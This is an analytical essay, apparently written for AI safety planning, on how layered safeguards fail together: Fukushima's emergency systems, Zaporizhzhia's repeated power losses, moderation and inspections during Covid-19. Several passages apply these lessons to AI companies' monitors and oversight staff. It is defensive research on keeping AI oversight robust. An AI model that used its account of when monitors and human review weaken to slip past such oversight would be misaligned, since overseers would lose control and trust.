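Japan's emergency plan relied on a command post called an off-site center, about five kilometers from the plant, where national, local and company officials were to run the response together. The earthquake cut its power, and its backup generator failed at first. Most of its phone lines were down, and many of the officials who should have gathered there couldn't reach it. The building also had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, though a government audit had recommended them two years earlier. On March 15, with radiation rising, the staff abandoned the center for the prefectural capital, about 60 kilometers from the plant.

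Radiation monitoring failed at nearly the same time. The wave, power cuts or broken data links disabled 23 of Fukushima Prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts. The national government's computer system for predicting where a radioactive plume would go needed data on the release from the plant, but the plant's data links were also down. Officials ran the system with assumed figures and didn't publish the results until later in March. By then, some people from the town of Namie had fled northwest, into an area where much of the fallout landed.

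At 9:23 p.m. on the first day, the government ordered people within three kilometers of the plant to leave. It widened the zone to 10 kilometers the next morning and 20 kilometers that evening, so some families moved several times. The parliamentary inquiry found that only about a fifth of residents in the host town knew of the accident when the first government order came. Some local officials learned of the orders from television. About 60 patients from hospitals and care homes died during or soon after the evacuation, many after long bus journeys without proper medical care.

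These outer layers were supposed to work when the inner ones failed. But they needed electricity, phones and roads in the same stretch of coast, so the conditions that made them necessary also disabled them.

### What the wave broke, and what planners had assumed

The shaking cut the grid lines, and the wave wrecked the shore pumps, flooded the basements and swept away some of the monitoring posts. Much of the other damage resulted from planning decisions. The generators, switchgear and batteries were located where they would be safe only if the water stayed low, so they all depended on the same estimate of the highest plausible wave.

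The usual rule for such estimates, according to the American Nuclear Society, is to take the most severe event in the historical record and add a margin for the limits of the data. Japan was supposed to follow this rule, but the plant's original design allowed for waves of only about three meters, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile. Later revisions raised this to about six. In 2008 the operator, TEPCO, calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send waves of up to 15.7 meters at the site. It asked a professional society to study the matter and built no new defenses in the meantime. Japanese courts have since disagreed on whether its executives should have acted.

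Japan's safety guidelines contained a second shared assumption, that designers did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power because somebody would soon restore the grid or the generators. Emergency planners had mostly prepared for a nuclear accident on an otherwise normal day, which is why the command post had no filters and communications relied on ordinary phone lines. A higher sea wall might have prevented the accident, but it would not have made the off-site center usable in a different one.

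The parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made. That seems right about the plant's vulnerability, but it makes the failures sound easier to predict than they were. Many competent people found the separate assumptions reasonable for decades, but they missed that the sea wall, the generators and the batteries could all fail together because of one wrong estimate. An AI company could make the same mistake if it designed its monitors, staff procedures and reports to regulators around a single estimate of what a model can do.

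### Equipment kept somewhere else

Regulators responded mainly by requiring portable equipment. In 2012 the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare for a long loss of power, whatever the cause. The industry's answer, known as FLEX, has three stages:

1. Operators first use the equipment already installed, including the batteries.
2. They then connect portable pumps and generators from protected stores at the site.
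3. Finally, they bring in more from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which are supposed to deliver within 24 hours.

Standard connectors allow one plant to use another's pumps. France set up a national rapid-response team with its own equipment, and Japanese operators put generator trucks and pumps on high ground.

A portable pump is slower and weaker than an installed one, and people have to drag it into place. But like the crude fifth layer in the earlier worked example, it is valuable because a flood in the basement doesn't make it more likely to fail. The approach also doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of the blackout.

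Fukushima had already shown the limits of this protection. TEPCO sent generator trucks on the first afternoon, but they got stuck in traffic and on damaged roads. Workers eventually got a truck in place, but then lost the cable in the explosion. Equipment stored far away is protected from a local disaster but has to be transported to the plant, so a remote store is least useful when the disaster also closes the roads. No accident on the scale of Fukushima has tested these stores since.

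### Seven pillars in a war

Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors. Russian forces seized it in early March 2022. That same week Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out seven "pillars", or conditions for keeping a nuclear plant safe in an armed conflict. The plant has been on the front line for most of the war, and the agency has kept inspectors there since September 2022.

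The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) judged six of the seven pillars fully or partly compromised between the end of May and the end of August 2025. The exception appears to have been physical integrity, since inspectors saw no damage to the reactors or the fuel stores. By December 2026 that pillar had been affected too, because inspectors had confirmed damage to the turbine hall of Unit 6 from a reported drone strike, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026).

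| Pillar | Condition at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Physical integrity | No damage to reactors or fuel stores in summer 2025; damage to a turbine hall by late 2026 |
| Safety systems and equipment | Working, but with less thorough maintenance than normal; a wait for spare parts delayed the generators' annual overhaul |
| Operating staff | Under constant stress, and hard to recruit so close to the front |
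| Off-site power | One working line out of ten in summer 2025; 28 total losses by November 2026 |
| Supply chain | Dependent on Russia; no diesel deliveries for most of 2026 |
| Radiation monitoring and emergency planning | Four off-site stations sending no data, no automatic data link to Ukraine's regulator, and a temporary emergency center |
| Communications | No official contact with Ukraine's regulator |

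A single war caused nearly everything in the table, and it weakened both the plant and outside oversight of it. Shelling damaged equipment. Occupation cut the plant off from the regulator that had licensed it, and a Russian regulator began its own licensing process. Fighting delayed the rotation of the agency's inspectors, and the plant's Russian-controlled management kept them out of parts of the turbine halls and the main spare-parts warehouse.

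A single shock can affect equipment and people at the same time, as an outage at Zaporizhzhia shows. On July 4, 2025, debris from an intercepted drone set off protective devices at a substation that supplied the plant's only working power line. The same air raid had sent the substation's staff to their shelters. The plant ran on its diesel generators for almost four hours.

### Twenty-eight power losses

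The July 2025 outage was the plant's ninth total loss of off-site power since the invasion. The twelfth came on December 13, 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. The main 750-kilovolt line has been out since March 24, 2026, the IAEA reported, leaving the plant with one smaller backup line. Xinhua's *IAEA warns of fragile nuclear safety after latest power loss* (2026) reported the 21st loss on July 3, and the 28th followed on November 25. The plant therefore lost off-site power 12 times in the first 46 months of the war and 16 times in the next eleven and a half, or about once every three weeks.

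Many of these outages lasted minutes or hours, but three were far longer. The longest lasted a month, from September 23 to October 23, 2025. Another began on August 20, 2026, and lasted 18 days. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) quotes Grossi's warning that the plant had faced a "possible station blackout" as its diesel ran down. The third, the November outage, lasted almost eleven days.

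Zaporizhzhia's 19 emergency generators all burn diesel, which trucks have to bring along roads within range of the fighting. In August 2026 the plant's director described those roads as under constant fire, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A delivery planned for May had still not arrived. The fighting that cut the power line was therefore also running down the fuel for the generators that replaced it. Some of the generators have started every time they were needed, which a beta-factor model would count as an impressive record for a large group of identical units. Having more generators does not prevent a fuel shortage, though, and portable equipment from a distant depot would have had to use the same roads.

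The plant coped by conserving its limited supplies. When the line failed in November, four generators started, but the operators soon switched off two of them to save fuel and turned off the site's heating in freezing weather. About 100 tonnes of diesel then arrived, reportedly the first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). On December 5, Ukrainian crews repaired the line during a local ceasefire that the agency had arranged, the ninth of its kind. The plant was again relying on one line, which was reconnected at 8:22 that evening, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

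### Did shutting down the reactors make the difference?

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi after a single loss of power, while Zaporizhzhia has lost its outside power supply 28 times without a release of radiation. An obvious explanation is that Zaporizhzhia's reactors have all been shut down for at least four years, so the remaining safeguards have had much less heat to remove.

A rough textbook formula, the Way–Wigner approximation, gives an idea of how much less. If a reactor ran for T seconds and stopped t seconds ago, its remaining heat as a share of full power is about

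0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

When the tsunami hit, about 50 minutes after shutdown, the three Fukushima reactors that had been running were each still producing roughly 1.1% of their full heat, or about 67 megawatts in total. Four years after shutdown, a reactor produces about 0.016% of its full heat, some 70 times less. All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia, which are larger, now produce about 3 megawatts together, not counting their spent fuel pools. These estimates assume three years of operation in both cases. The formula behind them probably overstates the heat that remains after several years, so the real gap is likely wider.

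The operators' actions in November 2026 fit this estimate. They switched off every pump that removes heat from the reactors and ran only the pumps for two spent fuel pools (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). The coolant warmed slowly but stayed within normal limits, and the operators planned to restart the pumps from time to time. By contrast, Fukushima's Unit 1 began to melt down after a few hours without cooling.

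The plant's low need for cooling also helped it withstand the loss of its reservoir, which drained after an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in June 2023. The operators drilled wells, which together with two older ones provide up to 300 cubic meters of water an hour. The IAEA found this enough for six reactors in cold shutdown. Running even one or two of them would require a new pumping station, which the operators don't expect to build until the war is over.

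Fukushima also gives some support to the load explanation. The three reactors that had been running melted down, while the three that were already shut down did not. But Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel, and Units 5 and 6 could share the surviving generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load.

The bigger problem is that Zaporizhzhia has never lost all its power. The wave at Fukushima Daiichi disabled nearly all the generators within minutes, while the war has repeatedly cut Zaporizhzhia's external lines but left its generators working. That difference alone could explain why one plant had meltdowns and the other has not. Fukushima Daini also avoided a meltdown because it kept one external line, even though its four reactors were running when the earthquake struck. So the outcome at Zaporizhzhia cannot be credited to low load alone. Low load has still helped the safeguards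 a great deal, by making the diesel last longer and giving negotiators weeks to arrange a repair. If the reactors had been running until the 18-day outage began, the generators would have had to power far more cooling with the same fuel.

The slow pace of the war also helped, because it gave operators time to drill wells and, in the summer of 2026, to raise the water level in all six spent fuel pools so that the water would take longer to boil if the diesel ran out. Both governments agreed to the ceasefires, although each blames the other for the attacks. Luck presumably helped as well, since a drone could have hit the fuel store instead of the turbine hall.

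Shutting down the reactors at Zaporizhzhia removed one of the plant's backup power sources. A running reactor can sometimes power its own plant when the grid fails, and the last running unit did so for several days in September 2022. After it stopped, the plant produced no electricity and depended entirely on its power lines and diesel generators. The shutdown was very probably a good trade because it greatly reduced the danger, but the plant still needs power.

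Halting an AI training run leaves no equivalent of the heat that a reactor keeps producing after shutdown, because the run stops creating new risks almost at once. But the halt does not affect models that customers are already using or that somebody has stolen. Those models would still need working safeguards if a war also disabled the data centers that run the monitors.

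## Content moderators sent home in the Covid-19 pandemic

In March 2020, the big social media companies sent home the people who reviewed material flagged by software because of Covid-19. The pandemic did not damage the companies' equipment, whereas the war around Zaporizhzhia both damaged equipment and wore down the people who ran it.

Content moderation is probably the closest historical parallel to AI monitoring. Software screens posts, removes clear violations and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Users can appeal removals, and staff check samples of what people see to estimate how much harmful material got through. AI companies divide the work between automated monitors and staff in much the same way. In 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter relied on tens of thousands of moderators, many of them contractors, according to Michigan Public (2020).

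Content moderation is an imperfect parallel to AI safety, because a platform makes millions of small decisions and one missed post is seldom a catastrophe. But the large number of decisions also makes it possible to see what happened when platforms sent their moderators home.

### Why reviewers couldn't take the work home

On March 12, 2020, Facebook told The Intercept (2020) that some review had to happen in the office for "safety, privacy and legal reasons." An employee of Accenture, a Facebook contractor, said nobody on a team of more than 20 had permission to work from home. Within a week, Facebook was sending its reviewers home anyway.

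Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg explained on Facebook's press call of March 18, 2020, why it was difficult to have contract reviewers work from home. Outside firms employed them, so Facebook had to negotiate new arrangements with those firms. Reviewing posts about suicide or abuse is distressing, and the offices provided mental health support and compulsory breaks, which would be hard to enforce at home. Reviewers also handled users' private data. Sarah Roberts, who studies commercial content moderation at UCLA, said that privacy agreements and data protection rules might prevent the largest platforms from using home workers at all. Many of their review centers were so secure that workers could bring nothing onto the floor.

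These rules protected the reviewers and the users whose posts they read. In the pandemic, the rules also made it hard to move human review out of the office, especially for the worst material. Facebook therefore moved the most sensitive work to its own full-time employees, and Zuckerberg promised to assign more people to suicide and self-injury content. By May, most contractors could review from home, but in October Facebook told The Intercept (2020) that reviewers still had to handle some of the most sensitive content in an office. Government safety inspectors, who also do much of their work in person, faced a similar problem in the same months.

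The moderation workload also rose. Between March 1 and mid-May, Facebook removed more than 2.5 million pieces of content meant to profit from the pandemic, such as offers of masks and test kits. Zuckerberg worried that isolation would make more users depressed or suicidal.

### Removals by category

Facebook, which owns Instagram, publishes how many pieces of content it "took action on" each quarter by removing them, covering them with a warning or disabling the account. The table gives these counts in millions. Those up to June 2020 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and the later ones come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* by Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of enforcement. The November report gives no figure for self-injury on Facebook. The reviewers went home about two weeks before the end of the first quarter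 of 2020.

| Category | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.91 | Not given |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 13.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 34.9 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
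| Hate speech, Facebook | 5.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

In the second quarter, actions on self-injury fell by almost 80% on Instagram and by nearly half on Facebook. Actions on child exploitation fell by about half on Instagram but rose slightly on Facebook.

Rosen (2020), introducing the August report, attributed the three falls to the shortage of reviewers. In these categories, reviewers also help improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. Better matching had helped raise Instagram's self-injury count by 40% in the first quarter, according to Facebook's press call of May 12, 2020. Even automatic removals therefore depended on reviewers, because the software has fewer images to match when reviewers confirm fewer new ones. Each missing human decision probably meant several fewer removals.

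Actions against hate speech rose instead, more than doubling on Facebook and quadrupling on Instagram. Rosen credits new software, which Facebook had extended to more languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The rise therefore doesn't show that the old software worked adequately without human moderators.

In March, Zuckerberg had expected fewer misses in categories where Facebook's software found a high share of the removed content before any user reported it. This share, which Facebook publishes, turned out to be a poor predictor. In the first quarter it was almost 90% for both self-injury on Instagram and hate speech on Facebook, but actions on self-injury then fell sharply while actions on hate speech rose sharply. The share doesn't measure how often a person had to make the decision, or how much the software relied on people to train it. An AI company could make the same mistake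 if it assumed that a monitor that raises 90% of all alerts is 90% independent of its staff.

The counts themselves are also a poor measure of safety, because

actions = harmful posts × share caught + harmless posts hit by mistake

The number of posts removed can fall because the platform caught less or because users posted less, and it can rise because of better detection, more hatred or more mistakes.

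The self-injury figures for Facebook are also weak evidence of the pandemic's effect, because they were already erratic before the spring. The number of actions doubled in the last quarter of 2019, then fell by two thirds in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were in their offices for all but the last two weeks. That drop was larger than the one in the spring.

The Instagram figures are better evidence. Actions in both categories fell when the reviewers left and returned to their earlier level as reviewing capacity recovered. Better matching had raised the first-quarter baseline, but even compared with late 2019, actions on self-injury content fell by about 70%.

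### Appeals and measurement stopped too

Facebook's reviewers judged what the software had flagged, read users' reports and decided appeals. They also labeled samples of viewed posts to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. With too few reviewers to do all of this, the company prioritized first reviews of severe cases over appeals and stopped sampling posts to measure prevalence. It told users who reported a post that it could not review every report.

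Each decision was sensible, since an hour spent labeling a sample removes no harmful content. But together they weakened user reports, which catch what the software misses; appeals, which correct wrongful removals; and sampling, which measures how much harm gets through. On the May call, Rosen had described prevalence as "perhaps most important" among the company's measures. All three checks depended on the same workforce, although they looked like separate layers.

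Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) reported that appeals fell to almost zero in every category. Users could still register disagreement, and Rosen says that staff looked at many of these cases. Facebook also restored 533,000 posts removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 removed under its organized hate rules, all without an appeal.

For the second quarter, Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of violent content or of adult nudity. It estimated that self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views, the same upper limit as before the pandemic, but that share could have risen eightfold, from 0.005% to 0.04%, without exceeding the limit. Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech for the third quarter, at 0.10% to 0.11% of views, so there was no earlier figure to show whether the extra removals had reduced how much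 of it people saw.

One user in India could not appeal to Facebook after a human reviewer removed their Punjabi-language post under the company's rules on dangerous organizations. The removal also automatically restricted the user's account. According to Techdirt, Facebook told the user that the decision was final because Covid-19 had reduced its capacity for reviews. After the user turned to the Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule the company, Facebook restored the post and called the removal an error. ThePrint reports that Facebook couldn't identify which words had led to the removal. In April 2021 the board was still urging Facebook to restore human review and appeals to their pre-pandemic levels.

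### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube faced the same shortage of reviewers and described two options in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It could remove only what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove videos without human review, which would also take down some harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option, so its moderation failed closed, erring toward removing too much rather than too little.

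YouTube's removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. The first-quarter figure is from the Cato Institute; TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. YouTube accepted the most mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

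The reinstated videos make up 1.4% of all removals, which is a minimum for the error rate. Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals, and presumably did so more often when they had a good case, so neither the 1.4% nor the 50% success rate of appeals applies to the rest. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. Without this check, YouTube could have wrongly removed far more than 161,000 videos. Many of these mistakes would have mattered little, since about two thirds of the removed videos had at most ten views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

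A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to fail closed. Suppose that a video breaks the rules with probability p, that leaving up a bad video does harm H, and that removing a good one does harm W. Removal is then the better choice when

p > W / (W + H)

If a missed video and a wrongful removal are equally harmful, the platform should remove anything more likely than not to break the rules. If a missed video is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10%, which is why it was reasonable to accept more wrongful removals on child safety. A platform can send uncertain cases to reviewers when they are available, but without them its software has to either remove each video or leave it up.

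W also depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, although it warned of delays. It also issued no strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. Both measures made wrongful removals less harmful, and failing closed was easier to justify because another layer still worked. Facebook removed fewer self-injury posts, which looks like failing open, but its software removed more hate speech, and most users had no normal appeal.

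YouTube also said in its March announcement that it might take an intermediate option, leaving some unreviewed videos online but keeping them out of search results and recommendations. An AI company could similarly let a model keep working but hold back its riskiest actions until someone is free to check them. Pausing a training run is usually easy to reverse, so W is small and failing closed is attractive. W is much larger for a model that customers depend on every hour.

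### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all these numbers come from the companies themselves. The best independent comparison is a test that the European Commission repeats using the same method. Campaign groups and public bodies report posts that they consider illegal hate speech and record how many the platforms remove. *Countering illegal hate speech online* (European Commission, 2021) gives the results for spring 2021.

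| Share of reported posts removed | December 2019 | March–April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 87.6% | 70.2% |
| YouTube | 79.7% | 58.8% |
| Instagram | 42% | 66.2% |
| Twitter | 35.9% | 49.8% |

Facebook thus removed a smaller share of the hate speech that outsiders reported, even though its total removals had more than doubled during 2020. This is possible because most of the extra removals came from software, while the Commission's test begins with a report from a person. But the decline may have had causes other than Covid-19. Instagram and Twitter improved during the pandemic, and the second test took place a year after the reviewers went home. The share of reports that the platforms assessed within 24 hours also kept falling after 2021, from 81% to 64.4%, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

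*La haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020) describes a test of moderation in France during the first lockdown. The campaign groups UEJF, SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie reported 1,110 hateful tweets, and Twitter removed 126 of them within three to five days. Facebook removed 53 of 78 reported posts. Using a fixed list of insults and slogans, the groups also found 43% more hateful tweets in the first six weeks of lockdown than in the six weeks before. This suggests a heavier moderation load, but the groups had no removal rates from before the lockdown to compare with, and they were taking Twitter to court at the time. Even before the pandemic, moderation missed many posts. Gizmodo cites an experiment published in January 2020 in which Facebook removed only about half of 300 posts that researchers believed broke its rules.

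The clearest evidence of several organizations failing together comes from the removal of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, works to find such images and get them taken down. The BBC's *Coronavirus* reports that 1,498 web addresses with this material came down between March 16 and April 15, 2020, compared with 14,947 in the previous four weeks. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Online Child Protection during COVID-19* gives a lower starting figure of 12,627, but the fall is close to 90% either way.

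The charity gives three reasons: at least three similar hotlines abroad had closed for a time and eight more were working under severe limits; moderators at internet companies could not review such material from home; and the charity's own staff were too stretched to chase up slow removals. Meanwhile, public reports to the charity between late March and early July rose by about half on the year before, according to *Hotline sees 50% increase in public reports of online child sexual abuse* (2020). Referrals to the police from teachers and social workers fell, so an older, offline safeguard had weakened as well.

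The charity had prepared better than most. The British government classed its analysts as key workers, and they kept working from the office in two separate teams so that an infection in one would not necessarily stop the other. This helped the charity keep finding the images, but taking them down still required people at other organizations, many of whom had gone home.

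## Safety inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic sent content moderators home and kept government inspectors out of workplaces and factories. AI regulators are too new to have much of a record in a crisis, so older inspection agencies are a better guide to how government oversight, the outermost safety layer, fails.

A regulator can weaken by losing capacity, meaning the staff, money or access it needs to do its work. Even with its capacity intact, it can weaken when something more urgent takes its attention. A travel ban reduces the capacity of every inspectorate whose staff have to travel, while almost any large event, even a stock market boom, can divert a regulator's attention.

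### Half the inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for protecting 130 million American workers at more than 8 million sites. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the department's internal watchdog, compares February 1 to October 26, 2020, with the same months of 2019. Complaints rose by 15%, from 20,391 to 23,447, while inspections fell by half, from 26,174 to 13,010. The number of complaints per inspection rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

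That ratio is only a rough measure of strain, because OSHA also inspects workplaces that nobody has complained about. It suspended most of these planned on-site visits, which target industries with known hazards. About 9,700 of the 2020 complaints concerned Covid-19. Complaints about everything else fell by a third, presumably in part because many workplaces had closed, while inspections unrelated to Covid-19 fell by 55%.

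Only 9% of OSHA's inspections concerned Covid-19, so the virus did not simply take over inspectors' attention. Of those 1,133 Covid-19 inspections, 682 followed a death. OSHA received 11,041 complaints and referrals about the virus and opened an inspection in response to 4% of them. The main problem was limited capacity, because OSHA had entered the pandemic with a historically low number of inspectors and had restricted travel and visits to protect its own staff.

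Most of the inspections that did take place were remote, by phone, video or email. OSHA did not record which inspections were remote until the auditors raised the matter, so it could not compare them with visits. A 2017 audit gives some idea of what a visit adds. For about a third of the citations it reviewed, employers fixed the hazard during the inspection or within 24 hours of OSHA finding it. For the rest, they fixed it an average of 86 days after the inspection. An inspector on a video call also sees mostly what the employer chooses to show.

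A later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022), found that OSHA had closed inspections without making sure employers had sent all the evidence it requested to show they had dealt with the hazard. OSHA also lacked complete figures for workplace infections, because it didn't require employers to report every case. Unlike Facebook, which had stopped measuring how much harmful content got through, OSHA never had a full measure of the harm it was trying to prevent.

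Other federal agencies had enforcement staff on site in high-risk industries who could have passed on what they saw, but OSHA didn't use this possible backup. Another audit from the same office, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022), found that OSHA had no up-to-date agreements with these agencies and didn't track the referrals they made.

### Did the state programs add diversity?

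Many American states run their own workplace safety programs, which OSHA approves and monitors. By October 26, 2020, these programs had cited 1,679 violations in Covid-19 inspections, compared with 295 cited by OSHA itself. The difference is only limited evidence that separate agencies fail independently, because six states (Michigan, California, Washington, Nevada, Minnesota and Oregon) account for 93% of the state total. Of the 15 other programs that cited any violations, 13 cited ten or fewer.

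Different laws explain only part of the gap. OSHA had no rule on airborne disease and did not issue an emergency one, so its inspectors had to rely on older rules, such as those on respirators, or on employers' general duty to provide a safe workplace, which they cited only three times. California had had a standard for airborne disease in health care since 2009. But Virginia, the first state to adopt an emergency Covid-19 rule, cited just 22 violations, and Michigan adopted its rule only 12 days before the count ended. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 65% of OSHA's Covid-19 inspections were still open and could lead to violations.

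Even the active states did not give any workplace a second layer of protection, because private employers in Michigan answer to the state's inspectors and those in Texas answer to OSHA's. Workers in Texas whose workplaces were no longer being inspected gained nothing from Michigan's inspections. Separate programs were useful because they made it less likely that inspections would fail everywhere at once, but they don't add another factor for the same workplace to the formula for joint failure. AI regulation is potentially better in this respect, because a company such as OpenAI answers to both California and the European Union, and one regulator could in principle catch what the other misses.

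### Three foreign drug plants in seven months

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, and more than half of these are abroad. In March 2020 it paused all but "mission critical" inspections. Giaquinto, Auchincloss and Schnedar report in *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During Covid-19* that the agency inspected three foreign plants between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. Domestic inspections fell from about 400 to 52.

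GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows the trend over a longer period. The FDA's fiscal year starts in October, so the 2020 row includes five months before the pandemic disrupted inspections.

| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
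| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

India, which has more plants supplying the United States than any other foreign country, went from 305 inspections in 2019 to nine in 2021.

The FDA chose its few inspections well. In fiscal 2021, 30% of them found problems serious enough to call for regulatory action, up from 13% in 2019. Applied to the total number of inspections, those shares give about 110 serious cases in 2021 and 217 in 2019. Serious findings fell by only about half while inspections fell by 78%, because the agency concentrated on plants it already had reason to suspect. But this approach can't find problems at plants that nobody suspects, which is partly what routine inspections are for.

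During the pandemic, the FDA also began announcing domestic inspections in advance to protect its staff and the manufacturers, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2021). The agency normally announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, and GAO had criticized this because it gave manufacturers time to fix problems.

### What the FDA used instead

The FDA had several substitutes for a visit, and each had a gap:

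- **Foreign regulators' reports.** The FDA could accept European inspections in place of its own.
- **Records requests.** It could ask a plant for its documents, which often sufficed for approving a new drug but did not meet the legal requirement for routine surveillance.
- **Tests at the border.** Sampling imported drugs can reveal a bad batch, but it can't confirm that a factory meets quality standards.
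- **Live video.** The agency introduced this in April 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, and used it relatively rarely.

Inspection reports from foreign regulators were the closest to a real replacement for the FDA's own inspections. The FDA substituted them for about 100 inspections in fiscal 2019 and just over 160 in 2020, an increase that made up for less than a tenth of the inspections it had lost. The number fell in the next two years because the other regulators had also cut back, which shows how a shared cause undermines a backup. Before the pandemic, the FDA had inspected more plants in China and India than any other foreign regulator, so other agencies' reports were scarcest where it most needed them.

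The effect on patients depended on whether a drug was already on sale. If a new drug needed an inspection and nothing could substitute for it, approval had to wait, so the approval process failed closed. Giaquinto and colleagues reported 48 delayed drug products between March 2020 and March 2021, six of which the FDA considered mission critical. Routine surveillance failed open, because a plant whose drugs were already on the market could keep selling them when the FDA postponed its inspection.

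### Inspections after the emergency

The FDA missed more than 1,000 of the inspections it had planned for fiscal 2020. Its rules gave priority to plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, and that group grew as visits were postponed. GAO warned that inspections of overdue plants would displace inspections of plants that posed a greater risk. The share of planned surveillance inspections going to higher-risk plants did not begin to recover until fiscal 2024.

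Staffing got worse after travel resumed. Investigator vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 investigator positions and lost the same number. In its China office, seven of nine posts were empty. New investigators need two or three years before they can inspect foreign plants alone. By May 2024, about 63% of investigators had been in the job for less than five years.

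GAO had already reported vacancies at the FDA before the pandemic, and investigators who quit complained mostly about travel and pay. The pandemic then made the job less attractive by comparison, since many other jobs now allowed people to work from home. In fiscal 2023 the FDA still carried out 36% fewer inspections than in 2019, and officials expected 2024 to fall short of the 2019 level too. A second shock in those years would have hit the FDA before it had recovered from the first, much as Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico soon after Irma.

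### When shareholders look elsewhere

Attention is harder to study than capacity because nobody records it. *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (Kempf, Manconi and Spalt, 2017) offers a way to study it in large investors such as mutual funds, which monitor the managers of the companies they own.

Suppose two similar companies make furniture. One has a large shareholder that also owns many bank shares, and the other's shareholders own none. A banking crisis gives the first company's shareholder a reason to watch the banks instead of the furniture maker. Nothing has changed in the furniture business, so if the first company's managers start behaving differently from the second's, the shareholder's distraction is a plausible cause.

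American investors above a certain size must report their holdings every quarter, which allowed Kempf and colleagues to calculate a distraction score for each company:

D = sum over investors and other industries of (importance of the investor to the company) × (share of the investor's portfolio in the other industry) × (shock)

The shock equals 1 if an industry other than the company's own had the highest or lowest return of 12 industries that quarter, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two investors matter equally to a company, and one has 40% of its portfolio in an industry that has just crashed while the other has no exposure to any shock, the company's score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

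The first full draft, Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2014), covers 1980 to 2010 and compares companies within the same industry and quarter, so a general boom or recession can't explain the results. The score also seems to measure what it should. When it is high, investors ask fewer questions on earnings calls and make fewer proposals at shareholder meetings, according to a summary with the same title (Manconi 2016).

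A one-standard-deviation rise in distraction made an acquisition 29% more likely, so a hypothetical 2% chance would become about 2.6%. The extra deals were mostly purchases in unrelated industries, which tend to benefit managers more than owners, and the buyers' shares did badly over the next three years. Managers were also more likely to cut dividends and less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. In the 2014 draft, the same rise in distraction made chief executives 42% more likely to receive stock options dated to a day when the share price was at its lowest for the month.

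Boards and undistracted shareholders could have made up for the missing attention, but this evidence suggests they did not fully do so. Kempf and colleagues also point out that managers need not have noticed the distraction, because if they propose bad deals all the time, more will get through whenever fewer people are checking.

The study is limited evidence about regulators because it infers distraction from investors' portfolios without observing it directly. The harm it found was financial loss to shareholders rather than reduced safety. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies may also stop monitoring one of them more readily than a regulator would neglect a legal duty.

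### Distracted regulators

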